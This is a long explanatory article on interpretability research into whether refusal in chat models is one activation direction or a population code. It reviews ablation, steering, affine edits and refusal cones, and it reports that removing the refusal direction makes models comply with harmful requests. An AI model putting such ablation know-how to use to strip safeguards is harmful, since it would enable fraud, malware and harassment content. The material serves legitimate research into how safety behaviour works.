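# Is refusal in language models a single direction or an entangled population code?

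## What would it mean for refusal to be one direction or a population code?

Refusal means that a chat model, a language model trained to converse and follow instructions, declines a request. Developers train models to refuse mainly so that they will not help with harmful tasks. For example, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a U.S. president is addicted to heroin. The model replied that it could not create content that defames a president or anyone else, and offered to help with something else.

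Researchers have described what causes a refusal inside a language model in two ways. In the first, a single quantity rises when a request resembles those the model was trained to decline, and the model refuses when that quantity is high enough. Geometrically, the quantity is a position along one direction in a large space. The second describes refusal as a population code, a neuroscience term for information that many units carry jointly and no single unit carries alone. The two descriptions are compatible, as some simple geometry shows.

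### Activations, directions and angles

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it. The residual stream is this running sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added so far.

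A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r of length one, whose entries weight the units. The projection of an activation x onto r, written r·x, measures how far x extends along r. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Researchers interpret the projection as the strength of some feature. This interpretation rests on the hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), that a network's activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A refusal direction is one whose strength in the activation affects how likely the model is to refuse.

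Cosine similarity compares two directions by projecting one unit vector onto the other. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. Neuroscientists use the same measure to compare states of a neural population (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026, *The geometry of cognition*). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so even a modest value is well above chance. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees, between two directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, one for refusing harmful requests and one for declining questions about the model itself. The two directions overlap somewhat, but both are differences from the same set of ordinary prompts, and a shared baseline raises the cosine by itself.

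### Estimating a direction, removing it, adding it

Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction as a difference in means, subtracting the average activations on a set of harmless prompts from the average on a set of harmful ones. The result reflects every average difference between the two sets, including differences in subject, tone and vocabulary. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of an experiment in which every ripe apple is red, so a brain response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. The same concern applies to refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained a classifier to tell justified refusals from false ones, meaning refusals of harmless requests. It was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, but they warn that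 differences in wording could explain the score.

Two interventions go further than averages can. Directional ablation sets the component of an activation along r to zero:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Because r has length one, r·x′ comes out as exactly zero, and everything at right angles to r stays as it was. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on something along r. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

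x′ = x + a r

This raises the component along r by a. If the model now refuses requests it used to answer, increasing that component is enough to cause refusal. When Arditi and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 7B this way and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Neither result identifies what the direction represents. An ablation that stops refusals may have removed refusal itself or an earlier step that refusal depends on, such as recognizing that the request is harmful. Steering may push an activation outside the range that any real prompt produces. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, use both formulas and treat the interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant, but do not claim that they prove it mediates refusal.

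### Two units that both mix refusal with topic

Suppose a network has only two units. Let R be the strength of refusal and T the presence of some topic, say medicine, and let the units respond as

n1 = R + T  and  n2 = R − T.

| Request | R | T | n1 | n2 | n1 + n2 | n1 − n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, not medical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered, medical | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
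| Refused, not medical | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Refused, medical | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each unit mixes refusal and topic, so an experimenter who recorded only the first would see the value 1 both for a medical question that the model answers and for a non-medical request that it refuses. But n1 + n2 equals 2R whatever the topic, and n1 − n2 equals 2T whether or not the model refuses. The refusal direction gives both units equal weight, the topic direction gives them opposite weights, and the two directions are at right angles. Ablating the refusal direction therefore turns the activation (R + T, R − T) into (T, −T), which removes refusal and leaves topic intact. Silencing the first unit instead changes n1 + n2 to R − T, which mixes the two variables.

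So refusal in this network is both one direction and a population code, because a direction is a pattern over many units. The mixing is linear, since the effects of R and T add. Neuroscientists call mixed selectivity nonlinear when a unit's response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a rotation. If a network has two features with one unit each, rotating the space by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream's coordinates have no special status. One could rotate them all and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats such codes as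 distributed only in a trivial sense. Finding that single entries of the residual stream respond to both refusal and other features is therefore very little evidence about whether refusal is one direction. The claim that refusal is an entangled population code must mean that the feature directions themselves overlap, or that no fixed direction captures refusal. Overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, a condition known as superposition. For example, a third feature added to the two-unit network could not be perpendicular to both of the others.

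Real brains show a pattern similar to that of the two-unit network. Ames and Churchland (2019), in *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*, recorded 1,150 units while two monkeys pedalled with one arm at a time. Most units were active whichever arm moved, but the population's activity for each arm lay largely along different directions. Five directions fitted to activity for one arm captured 65 to 69 per cent of the variance in fresh data from that arm, but only 2 to 7 per cent when the other arm pedalled.

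In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025), monkeys judged the dominant colour of a checkerboard. Neurons with very different firing patterns tracked the same decision variable, each through its own response curve. Many of those curves were not straight lines, so the population's activity followed a bent path as the variable rose. A code can therefore have one dimension without being one direction, though arguments about refusal sometimes treat the two as the same.

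### Four rival claims

With mixing across units out of the way, four claims about refusal remain in dispute.

The single-direction claim is that one direction carries refusal and little else. It comes from Arditi and colleagues, who reported such a direction in 13 open chat models.

The several-directions claim is that more than one direction, or a whole cone of them, controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) define a concept cone as all the weighted sums of a set of directions in which no weight is negative, provided that every such sum has the same effect on behaviour. For refusal, adding more of any direction in the cone should steadily raise the probability that the model refuses, and ablating that direction should make the model answer prompts it used to refuse without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

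The shared-axis claim is that many refusals have an axis in common, but that this axis overlaps with the model's representations of harm and topic. Part of the motivation is Joad and colleagues' finding that directions for different kinds of refusal point different ways, yet steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. Another part is a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), that models encode harmfulness and refusal as distinct features.

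According to the nonlinear claim, refusal depends on combinations of features that no fixed direction captures. In an extreme case, a model would refuse whenever exactly one of two features was present. If the four combinations were equally common, the average activation over refused prompts would equal the average over answered ones, so the difference in means would be zero even though the model followed a definite rule. Nobody proposes that refusal is this extreme. Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), whose work *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces* also summarises, used a nonlinear projection to argue that refusal activations form a complex curved surface rather than falling on two sides of a flat boundary. Bayones and colleagues warn that the projection methods can distort the geometry they display. Even a curved surface may have an effective direction running through it.

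| Claim | Effect of ablating one refusal direction | Directions estimated from different kinds of refusal | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | Refusal stops, other behaviour holds | Nearly parallel | A perpendicular direction that works as well, or wide side effects |
| Several directions or a cone | Refusal weakens or stops, and other directions still give control | Can differ widely, each effective | Every effective direction proves nearly parallel to one |
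| Shared axis with overlap | Refusal stops, and readings of harm or topic shift too | Differ, with a common part | Ablation leaves the overlapping features unchanged |
| Nonlinear | Works in some contexts and fails in others | Unstable, and may cancel in the average | One fixed direction works in every context |

A successful ablation, the result that first drew attention to the subject, does little to distinguish these four claims, because three of them predict it. More useful evidence comes from the side effects of ablation, the search for further directions, and tests of whether a direction found with one kind of prompt works on another.

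Under the shared-axis claim, we can calculate the side effects of ablating r. Let s be the unit direction of some other feature. Ablation changes the reading s·x by −(s·r)(r·x), which is minus the cosine between the two directions times the strength of refusal on that prompt. Features perpendicular to r are therefore unaffected. Features that overlap with r change most on the prompts the model was about to refuse, so a check that uses only harmless prompts could miss the damage.

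Experiments can find several refusal directions even when the model's decision depends on a single sum. For example, a refused request might set two perpendicular signals, p and q, to 1 each, with the model refusing whenever p + q exceeds 1.5. Removing either signal would stop the refusal, and adding either one, or any positive mixture, would push towards it. An experimenter would therefore find two refusal directions and a cone between them. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. But p and q would pass this test too. It bears on how many separate signals feed refusal, but doesn't rule out a single final readout that combines them.

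The answer may also depend on the type of refusal. Maskey and colleagues conclude that a single direction works for refusals of harmful requests, while the representation of false refusals varies with the user's task.

### What can be read, what has an effect, what the model uses

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three properties of a direction as one. A direction is readable if a classifier can use it to detect a feature, effective if altering it changes the model's behaviour, and used if the model's computation relies on it when nobody intervenes.

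A model may not use information that can be read from its activations. Olah gives the example of a network with a separate unit for each combination of shape and colour. A linear classifier can easily pick out red things from those units, but the network has no feature for red. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal, meaning that they are present in the activations but don't drive the output. Experiments support this concern, though not always conclusively. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the truth of a statement perfectly, but steering by small amounts along the fitted direction produced no ordered change in the answers. However, the model gave no truthful answers in that test before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

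Even when a feature can be both read and steered, the best direction for reading it is rarely the best for steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a graded series of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models, ranging from a direction adjusted to separate the two classes of text to the plain difference in means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, so that no direction could steer better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means than the best directions for reading.

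A variant of the two-unit network shows how this happens. Let n1 = R + T and n2 = T. The correct readout for refusal is n1 − n2, which subtracts the topic. To raise refusal without changing the topic, one adds to n1 only. Adding the readout direction instead, +1 to n1 and −1 to n2, raises refusal by 2 and lowers the topic by 1. The n2 term that cancels the topic in the readout also changes the topic when the direction is added.

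*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. Here too, the direction that best separated the cases was a poor choice for steering. It was a difference in means adjusted for the spread within each class, much like the reading end of Sadeghi and Becker's series. Steering with it raised the behavioural score only from 0.132 to 0.156 and produced stray refusals and repetition. A direction fitted for reading can sometimes steer well, since an average of several trained classifiers' directions reached 0.530.

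Use is the hardest property to establish. Pohl and colleagues write that "Use implies causality", which makes a causal effect necessary, but an effect under intervention does not by itself establish use. In a brain-computer interface, experimenters know in advance which neural activity is used because they build the readout themselves. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a fixed rule turned ten dimensions of neural activity into the two-dimensional velocity of a cursor. This left eight dimensions in which activity had no effect on the cursor, even if an observer could have decoded information from it.

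No one designed the readout for refusal in a chat model, so researchers have to infer it from the parts that write to a direction and the parts that respond to it. On the writing side, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) identifies a subset of earlier components whose outputs, when altered, reproduce the effect of intervening on the whole residual stream. Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They hold that an intervention should change behaviour through the pathway the account specifies, and that the account should predict the results of experiments it was not fitted to. For a refusal direction, that would include using its strength in unmodified activations to predict which of two equally harmful requests the model will decline.

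## What is the evidence that a single direction controls refusal?

The single-direction claim rests on experiments that Arditi and colleagues ran on 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They hypothesized that harmful requests, though different on the surface, all activate one intermediate feature that makes the model refuse. If so, erasing that feature should stop refusals of every kind of harmful request, and adding it should make the model refuse almost anything.

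To find the direction, they took the model's mean activations on harmful instructions from three public test sets and subtracted its mean activations on harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They then tried two interventions on fresh prompts. In the first, they ablated the direction while the models answered 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". By this measure, Llama-3 8B refused 95 per cent of the instructions normally and 1 per cent under ablation. A reply can contain none of these phrases and still give no help, so they also had a second model judge whether the replies were harmful. Ablation made harmful replies much more common too.

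The second test added the direction while the models answered harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, objected that yoga can be dangerous, which a direction representing harmfulness would explain at least as well as one representing refusal.

Ablation worked less consistently across models when they ran with their default system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent of requests without the system prompt but only 22.6 per cent with it. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 per cent. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B, which complied with 74.8 per cent without it and 79.2 per cent with it. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful content, so the ablated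 model may have refused because it was following those instructions. If that is right, Llama-2 can also refuse in a way that does not depend much on the ablated direction.

### Choosing one direction from many

A difference in means gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and five tokens between the end of a request and the start of the reply, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues ablated each candidate on a small validation set and measured how likely the model then was to open its reply with typical refusal words. They chose the candidate that lowered this likelihood the most, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction on harmless prompts had to make refusal words more likely, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last layers,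 where a direction might work only by blocking particular words such as "I".

The selected direction is therefore the best of many candidates, and some of its validation score will be luck. But luck on a small validation set does not explain a fall from 95 per cent to 1 per cent on 100 new test prompts. Selecting a direction this way supports the claim that each of these models has at least one direction with a large effect on refusal. Arditi and colleagues likewise describe their work as an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents.

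It is harder to conclude that only one direction controls refusal, because the procedure returns exactly one however many would have worked. The result doesn't show whether the next-best candidate was nearly parallel to the chosen direction or at right angles to it. It is also unsurprising that the chosen direction has small side effects on harmless prompts, because the procedure had already discarded candidates with large ones. The same applies, more weakly, to the finding that adding the direction causes refusal.

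Ablating any direction might also disturb a model enough to stop it refusing. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that ablating up to ten random directions did not change refusal rates in Qwen3 8B and 14B. In the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised the share of harmful requests the model carried out from 0.22 to 0.45. Ablating the difference in means raised that share from 0.20 to 0.80, so perhaps a third of the effect in this model could be general disturbance.

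Even so, random directions are a weak control, because they are nearly perpendicular to anything the model is likely to use. A stronger control would take 160 directions from an unrelated contrast, such as questions versus statements, apply the same selection process, and measure how much the selected direction lowers refusal.

### Does the direction work in other languages?

A direction estimated from English prompts might reflect English wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Russian, Thai and Yoruba. They tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families on 572 harmful prompts per language.

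Ablating the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language in which the model normally refused. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to near or above 90 per cent in the other languages. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages.

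Before any intervention, though, the models were much less safe in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9 per cent of the harmful requests in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, so they looked for the cause in how far prompts move along those directions. In English, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters. In other languages the clusters lay closer together, and the harmful prompts that the model answered fell in between. On this account, a harmful request in Korean moves the activation less far along the shared direction than one in English does. The clustering scores only partly support this. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored higher for separation than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model refuses reliably in German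 and rarely in Yoruba.

Transfer across languages is good evidence that the direction does not merely encode English vocabulary. It is weaker evidence against the direction encoding subject matter, because the prompts in every language are translations of the same originals. If harmful prompts mention weapons more often than harmless ones do, their translations will too, so a direction that partly represents weapons would also transfer.

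Testing languages in which a model rarely refuses helps somewhat with this problem, because it removes most refusals while keeping the subject matter the same. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Without intervention, the model complied with 25 per cent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. The table shows compliance on English and Belarusian prompts after directions from each language were ablated.

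| Source of the ablated direction | Compliance, English prompts | Compliance, Belarusian prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| English | near 1 | 0.99 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.90 or above |
| Bashkir | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Tajik | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English refusals, even though it came from translations of the same prompts. This suggests that a contrast in subject matter isn't enough, and that the difference in means captures refusal only if the model refuses some of the prompts. But the model may also handle Bashkir too poorly to yield a useful direction for any purpose. Qwen2.5-14B barely separated harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir (a clustering score of 0.05, against 0.36 in English), perhaps because its training data contained little of the language.

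Ivanova concludes that directions from languages like Bashkir and Tajik fail to change refusal reliably anywhere. To allow for high compliance at the start, she divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Δ is −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts, meaning that ablation made the model comply less, and zero for the Tajik direction on Tajik prompts. But the same formula gives about 0.63 for the Tajik direction on Belarusian prompts, a sizeable effect. Her other description of transfer, as graded, fits these numbers better.

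Adding the English direction also produced refusal less reliably in languages where the model rarely refused without it. It cut compliance from 0.25 to 0.01 in Belarusian, but only from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik.

### Newer models and models that reason first

Some newer models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they reply. These models can settle whether to refuse at any point in that reasoning, whereas an ordinary chat model has to do so by the first word of its answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four reasoning models. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning that included training to reason about safety policies.

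They first showed that the written reasoning affects the outcome. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought, and five replies for each chain. Replies to the same prompt agreed with each other much more when they followed the same chain than when they followed different ones. In one of the imitating models, the first sentence sometimes determined whether the model complied. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

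Next they estimated refusal directions from prompts and chains of thought that led consistently to refusal or consistently to compliance. This contrast is better than harmful against harmless because both groups contain harmful and borderline requests and differ in the model's behaviour. One direction came from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. Ablating either direction raised compliance on 24 requests that all four models normally refused, as the table shows. A score of 0 means a refusal and 1 means a specific, convincing answer.

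| Model | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

These effects are large but well short of the near-total loss of refusal in Llama-3 8B. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in reasoning models is harder to separate from general ability along a single direction, and ablation did reduce that ability somewhat. But the comparison with ordinary chat models is rough, because the score depends on detail as well as willingness, and replies that the model never finished counted as zero. A damaged model that tried to comply would therefore score much like one that still refused. Some of the shortfall could be due to damage rather than surviving refusal, and the averages alone aren't enough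 to distinguish the two.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different method to produce the addition half of the evidence in Qwen3 models. They trained sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Adding selected features that were active while a model was producing a refusal steered the models towards refusing. Usefully, this method did not rely on a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. However, they selected features using the text of refusals and counted refusals by stock phrases, so a feature for apologetic wording could both be selected and raise the refusal count.

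All of this work requires access to a model's activations, so it covers only open models. It is still unknown whether the largest closed models have a comparable direction.

### Why zero may be the wrong value

Ablation sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that nothing guarantees this. Typical activations can lie far from the origin, and a harmless prompt may have a component along the refusal direction that is well above or below zero.

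Ablation can give a misleading result even when one direction controls refusal. Suppose harmless prompts average 6 along r and harmful ones average 10. Ablation sets the value along r to zero, so it would move a typical harmful prompt from 4 units above the harmless average to 6 units below it. Now suppose harmless prompts average −5 and harmful ones 0. Ablation would leave a typical harmful prompt unchanged and raise harmless prompts to the level at which the model refuses.

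Their remedy is to measure from a reference point. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the strength of refusal becomes r·(x − m), where m is the average activation on harmless prompts. To remove refusal, one sets the component to its usual harmless value:

x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

In the first example, this sets the component to 6 for every prompt. A typical harmless prompt's component barely changes, whereas ordinary ablation would shift it by 6. Adding the full difference in means then moves the component to its average value on harmful prompts.

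Marshall and colleagues applied this edit to ten open models, including Llama 3 70B. The edit differed most sharply from ordinary ablation in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ablation reduced the model's output to strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit left it writing coherent text. Its activations showed that setting the component to zero was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This is only one architecture, and ablation evidently works in many transformers, presumably because their activations on harmless prompts happen to lie close enough to zero along r. Still, the result means that nonsense after ablation is poor evidence against a single direction.

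The affine edit also allows a stricter test of the single-direction claim than ablation does. If one component determined refusal, fixing its value should fix the refusal rate, whatever the prompt was about. Plain steering can't test this because it adds the same amount to prompts that start from different levels, whereas the affine edit starts harmful and harmless prompts from the same level. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt then came close together, and closer still when Marshall and colleagues pushed the component somewhat beyond its two averages. The rates still differed slightly, and in some of the other models no method gave full control.

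The remaining gap probably arises because the estimated direction is slightly off, or because later layers detect the harmful request from the rest of the activation. A more thorough erasure method did not close the gap in preliminary experiments and often made the results worse. For Llama 3 8B, this is fairly strong evidence for one dominant direction, though part of the effect remains unexplained.

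### How two different directions can pass both tests

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for refusal, and addition tests whether it is sufficient. A direction that passes both tests strongly controls refusal, but it need not be the direction the model uses, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that a model refuses whenever the component along a unit direction f exceeds 0.5, and that a perpendicular direction t represents some topic. A refused prompt has the activation x = f. An experimenter estimates the refusal direction from prompts in which harm and topic go together, and gets r = 0.8f + 0.6t. Ablating it gives

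x′ = f − 0.8(0.8f + 0.6t) = 0.36f − 0.48t

Ablating r lowers the component along f from 1 to 0.36, so the model stops refusing. Adding r to a neutral prompt raises that component to 0.8, so the model refuses. The estimate r passes both tests even though it is 37 degrees away from f, and ablating it also moves the topic reading from 0 to −0.48.

A second experimenter, whose harmful prompts happen to avoid the topic, gets 0.8f − 0.6t, which also passes both tests. The cosine between the two estimates is only 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees, so the experimenters might well report two distinct refusal directions even though the model was constructed to have one.

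An experimenter who stops after finding one direction that controls refusal has no evidence about whether other directions do too. Wollschläger and colleagues searched further and found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Joad and colleagues found that components of refusal remained after ablation.

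## Are there several independent directions that control refusal?

Experimenters who compute a refusal direction as a difference in means must then test it to learn what it does. Wollschläger and colleagues instead specified what a refusal direction should do, then used gradient descent to search for directions that do it. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusted the direction to reduce an error, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

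They required the two properties that define a refusal cone, which they call monotonic scaling (adding more of the direction makes refusal likelier) and surgical ablation (ablating it stops refusals of harmful prompts and changes nothing on harmless ones). The error is a weighted sum of three terms. The ablation term is high if the model, with the direction ablated, is unlikely to give a chosen answer to a harmful prompt. The addition term is high if the model, with the direction added, is unlikely to give a chosen refusal to a harmless prompt. The retain term penalizes changes on harmless prompts. At each position in an ordinary reply, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence

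Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the unaltered model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability under ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if ablation changes nothing and grows as the two sets of predictions move apart.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the trained direction raised compliance with harmful requests about as much as ablating the difference in means, and the gap was at most 2.3 percentage points in any model. Subtracting a fixed amount of the trained direction worked somewhat better than doing the same with the difference in means, with average compliance of 70 per cent against 66. The trained direction also had smaller side effects on most benchmarks, including a test of truthfulness. This suggests that the difference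 in means has a component that is not needed for refusal.

### Cones of up to five dimensions

To look for more than one direction, Wollschläger and colleagues trained several perpendicular directions at once. At each step they computed the error for these basis directions and for random mixtures of them, adjusted the basis to reduce the error, and made the directions perpendicular again. Keeping them perpendicular stops the search from returning the same direction several times. The mixtures use only non-negative weights, as the definition of a concept cone requires, because a negative weight would subtract one refusal direction while adding another. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the same construction to truthfulness, using a model's own yes-or-no answers to factual statements as training labels.

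They then drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. However, the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, they weakened so much at five dimensions that later experiments used the four-dimensional cone. Strictly, every direction in a concept cone must work, so the figure of five depends on how weak a direction one accepts.

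Within the Qwen 2.5 family, performance fell more slowly in the larger models as the cone's dimension increased. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that wider activations leave room for more distinct refusal directions, since the 14B model's activations have 5,120 entries and the 1.5B model's have 1,536. But 1,536 dimensions already have room for 1,536 perpendicular directions, so a shortage of space seems unlikely to limit a cone to four or five dimensions. They also found that causing refusals was easier than stopping them. Most directions in even the high-dimensional cones made the Qwen models refuse harmless requests when added to the activations.

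They also sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone on Gemma 2 2B and kept whichever worked best for each prompt. For comparison, they ablated a single trained direction, randomly sampled the same number of replies, and again kept the best. Using several directions worked better when the number of attempts was small, but the advantage disappeared as the number grew. They take this as a sign that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal.

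### How one readout can produce a cone

The following calculation suggests that most of these results do not require more than one mechanism. It extends the earlier example of two signals feeding one sum and is not from Wollschläger and colleagues' paper.

Let b1, b2, b3 and b4 be perpendicular unit directions, and let a single readout decide refusal:

w = (b1 + b2 + b3 + b4)/2

This w also has length one. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation x = s w, so that its refusal score w·x is s, and the model refuses any prompt that scores 0.8s or more. Ablating a unit direction r changes the score to

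w·x′ = s(1 − (w·r)²)

For each of b1, b2, b3 and b4, w·r is 1/2, so removing it lowers the score to 0.75s and the model answers. Any other unit vector in their cone is a mixture of the four with non-negative weights whose squares add up to 1. The weights therefore add up to at least 1, and since w·r is half their sum, it is at least 1/2. Removing any unit vector in the cone thus lowers the score to 0.75s or less, and adding one to a harmless prompt raises the score by at least half the amount added. The whole four-dimensional cone therefore has both required properties, even though the model has only one readout.

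The same reasoning works for N directions, with w equal to their sum divided by √N. The table gives the share of the score that ablation removes, for the worst member of the cone and the average over members drawn evenly from it. The last column gives the rise in score from adding the worst member, as a share of the rise from adding the same amount of w.

| Dimensions of the cone | Score removed, average member | Score removed, worst member | Effect of adding the worst member |
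|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 76% | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 73% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 20% | 45% |

These figures match the experiments in two ways. As the cone's dimension grows, its worst members weaken much faster than the average. Adding a direction also remains effective in larger cones than ablating it does, because the worst member's effect falls as 1/√N for addition and 1/N for ablation.

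In this account, the size of the largest cone depends on how far harmful prompts lie above the threshold. A five-dimensional cone narrowly fails with the threshold at 0.8s, but cones of up to nine dimensions work at 0.9s. Larger Qwen models might have larger cones because their harmful prompts lie closer to the threshold, relative to their scores, and not because they have more ways of refusing.

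The experiment that chose the best direction for each prompt fits a single readout less well. With one readout, w should be the best direction for every prompt, so choosing among its neighbours should gain nothing. The advantage it found could still arise with one readout if the trained direction was slightly off, or if ablating different directions produced more varied replies.

Perpendicular directions with the same effect also turn up for behaviours other than refusal. The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) starts with one vector that made a small Qwen model reply in computer code, then describes a search for perpendicular vectors that produced the same activations eight layers later. The model's activations have 2,048 entries, and more than 800 of the perpendicular vectors still made it write code. This suggests that perpendicular directions can have the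 same effect without being separate mechanisms.

The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so 800 perpendicular vectors equally aligned with a common readout direction could each have a cosine of only about 0.035 with it. Such vectors would have to be long to have much effect, and these were much longer than the original vector and stopped working when shortened to its length. However, the average of the first 20 vectors did not make the model write code, which does not fit a purely linear account, because averaging should have preserved whatever the vectors had in common.

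Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain that different vectors can steer alike if they differ only along directions that the later layers ignore. For example, if u is such a direction and v is a steering vector perpendicular to it, both of length one, then adding v and adding v + 5u have the same effect on the output, although the two vectors are 79 degrees apart. In tests of five traits, including formality and sentiment, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to the output. Vectors from two different estimation methods also had similar effects, even in a case where they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54). That case is hard to interpret, since the effects may be similar only because both are small.

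This argument is weaker against Wollschläger and colleagues, who required both addition and ablation to work. If an activation lies along v, ablating the direction of v + 5u removes only 1/26 of its component along v. A direction made up mostly of ignored components would therefore usually fail the ablation test.

### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other across layers. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v does not change the component along r at that layer, but the next layer computes a nonlinear function of the whole activation, so its output along r may change. Wollschläger and colleagues checked for this by training a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Ablating the trained direction weakened the difference in means,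 so part of the trained direction's effect may have come through that known direction.

They therefore introduced representational independence, which requires of two directions λ and μ that, at each layer examined,

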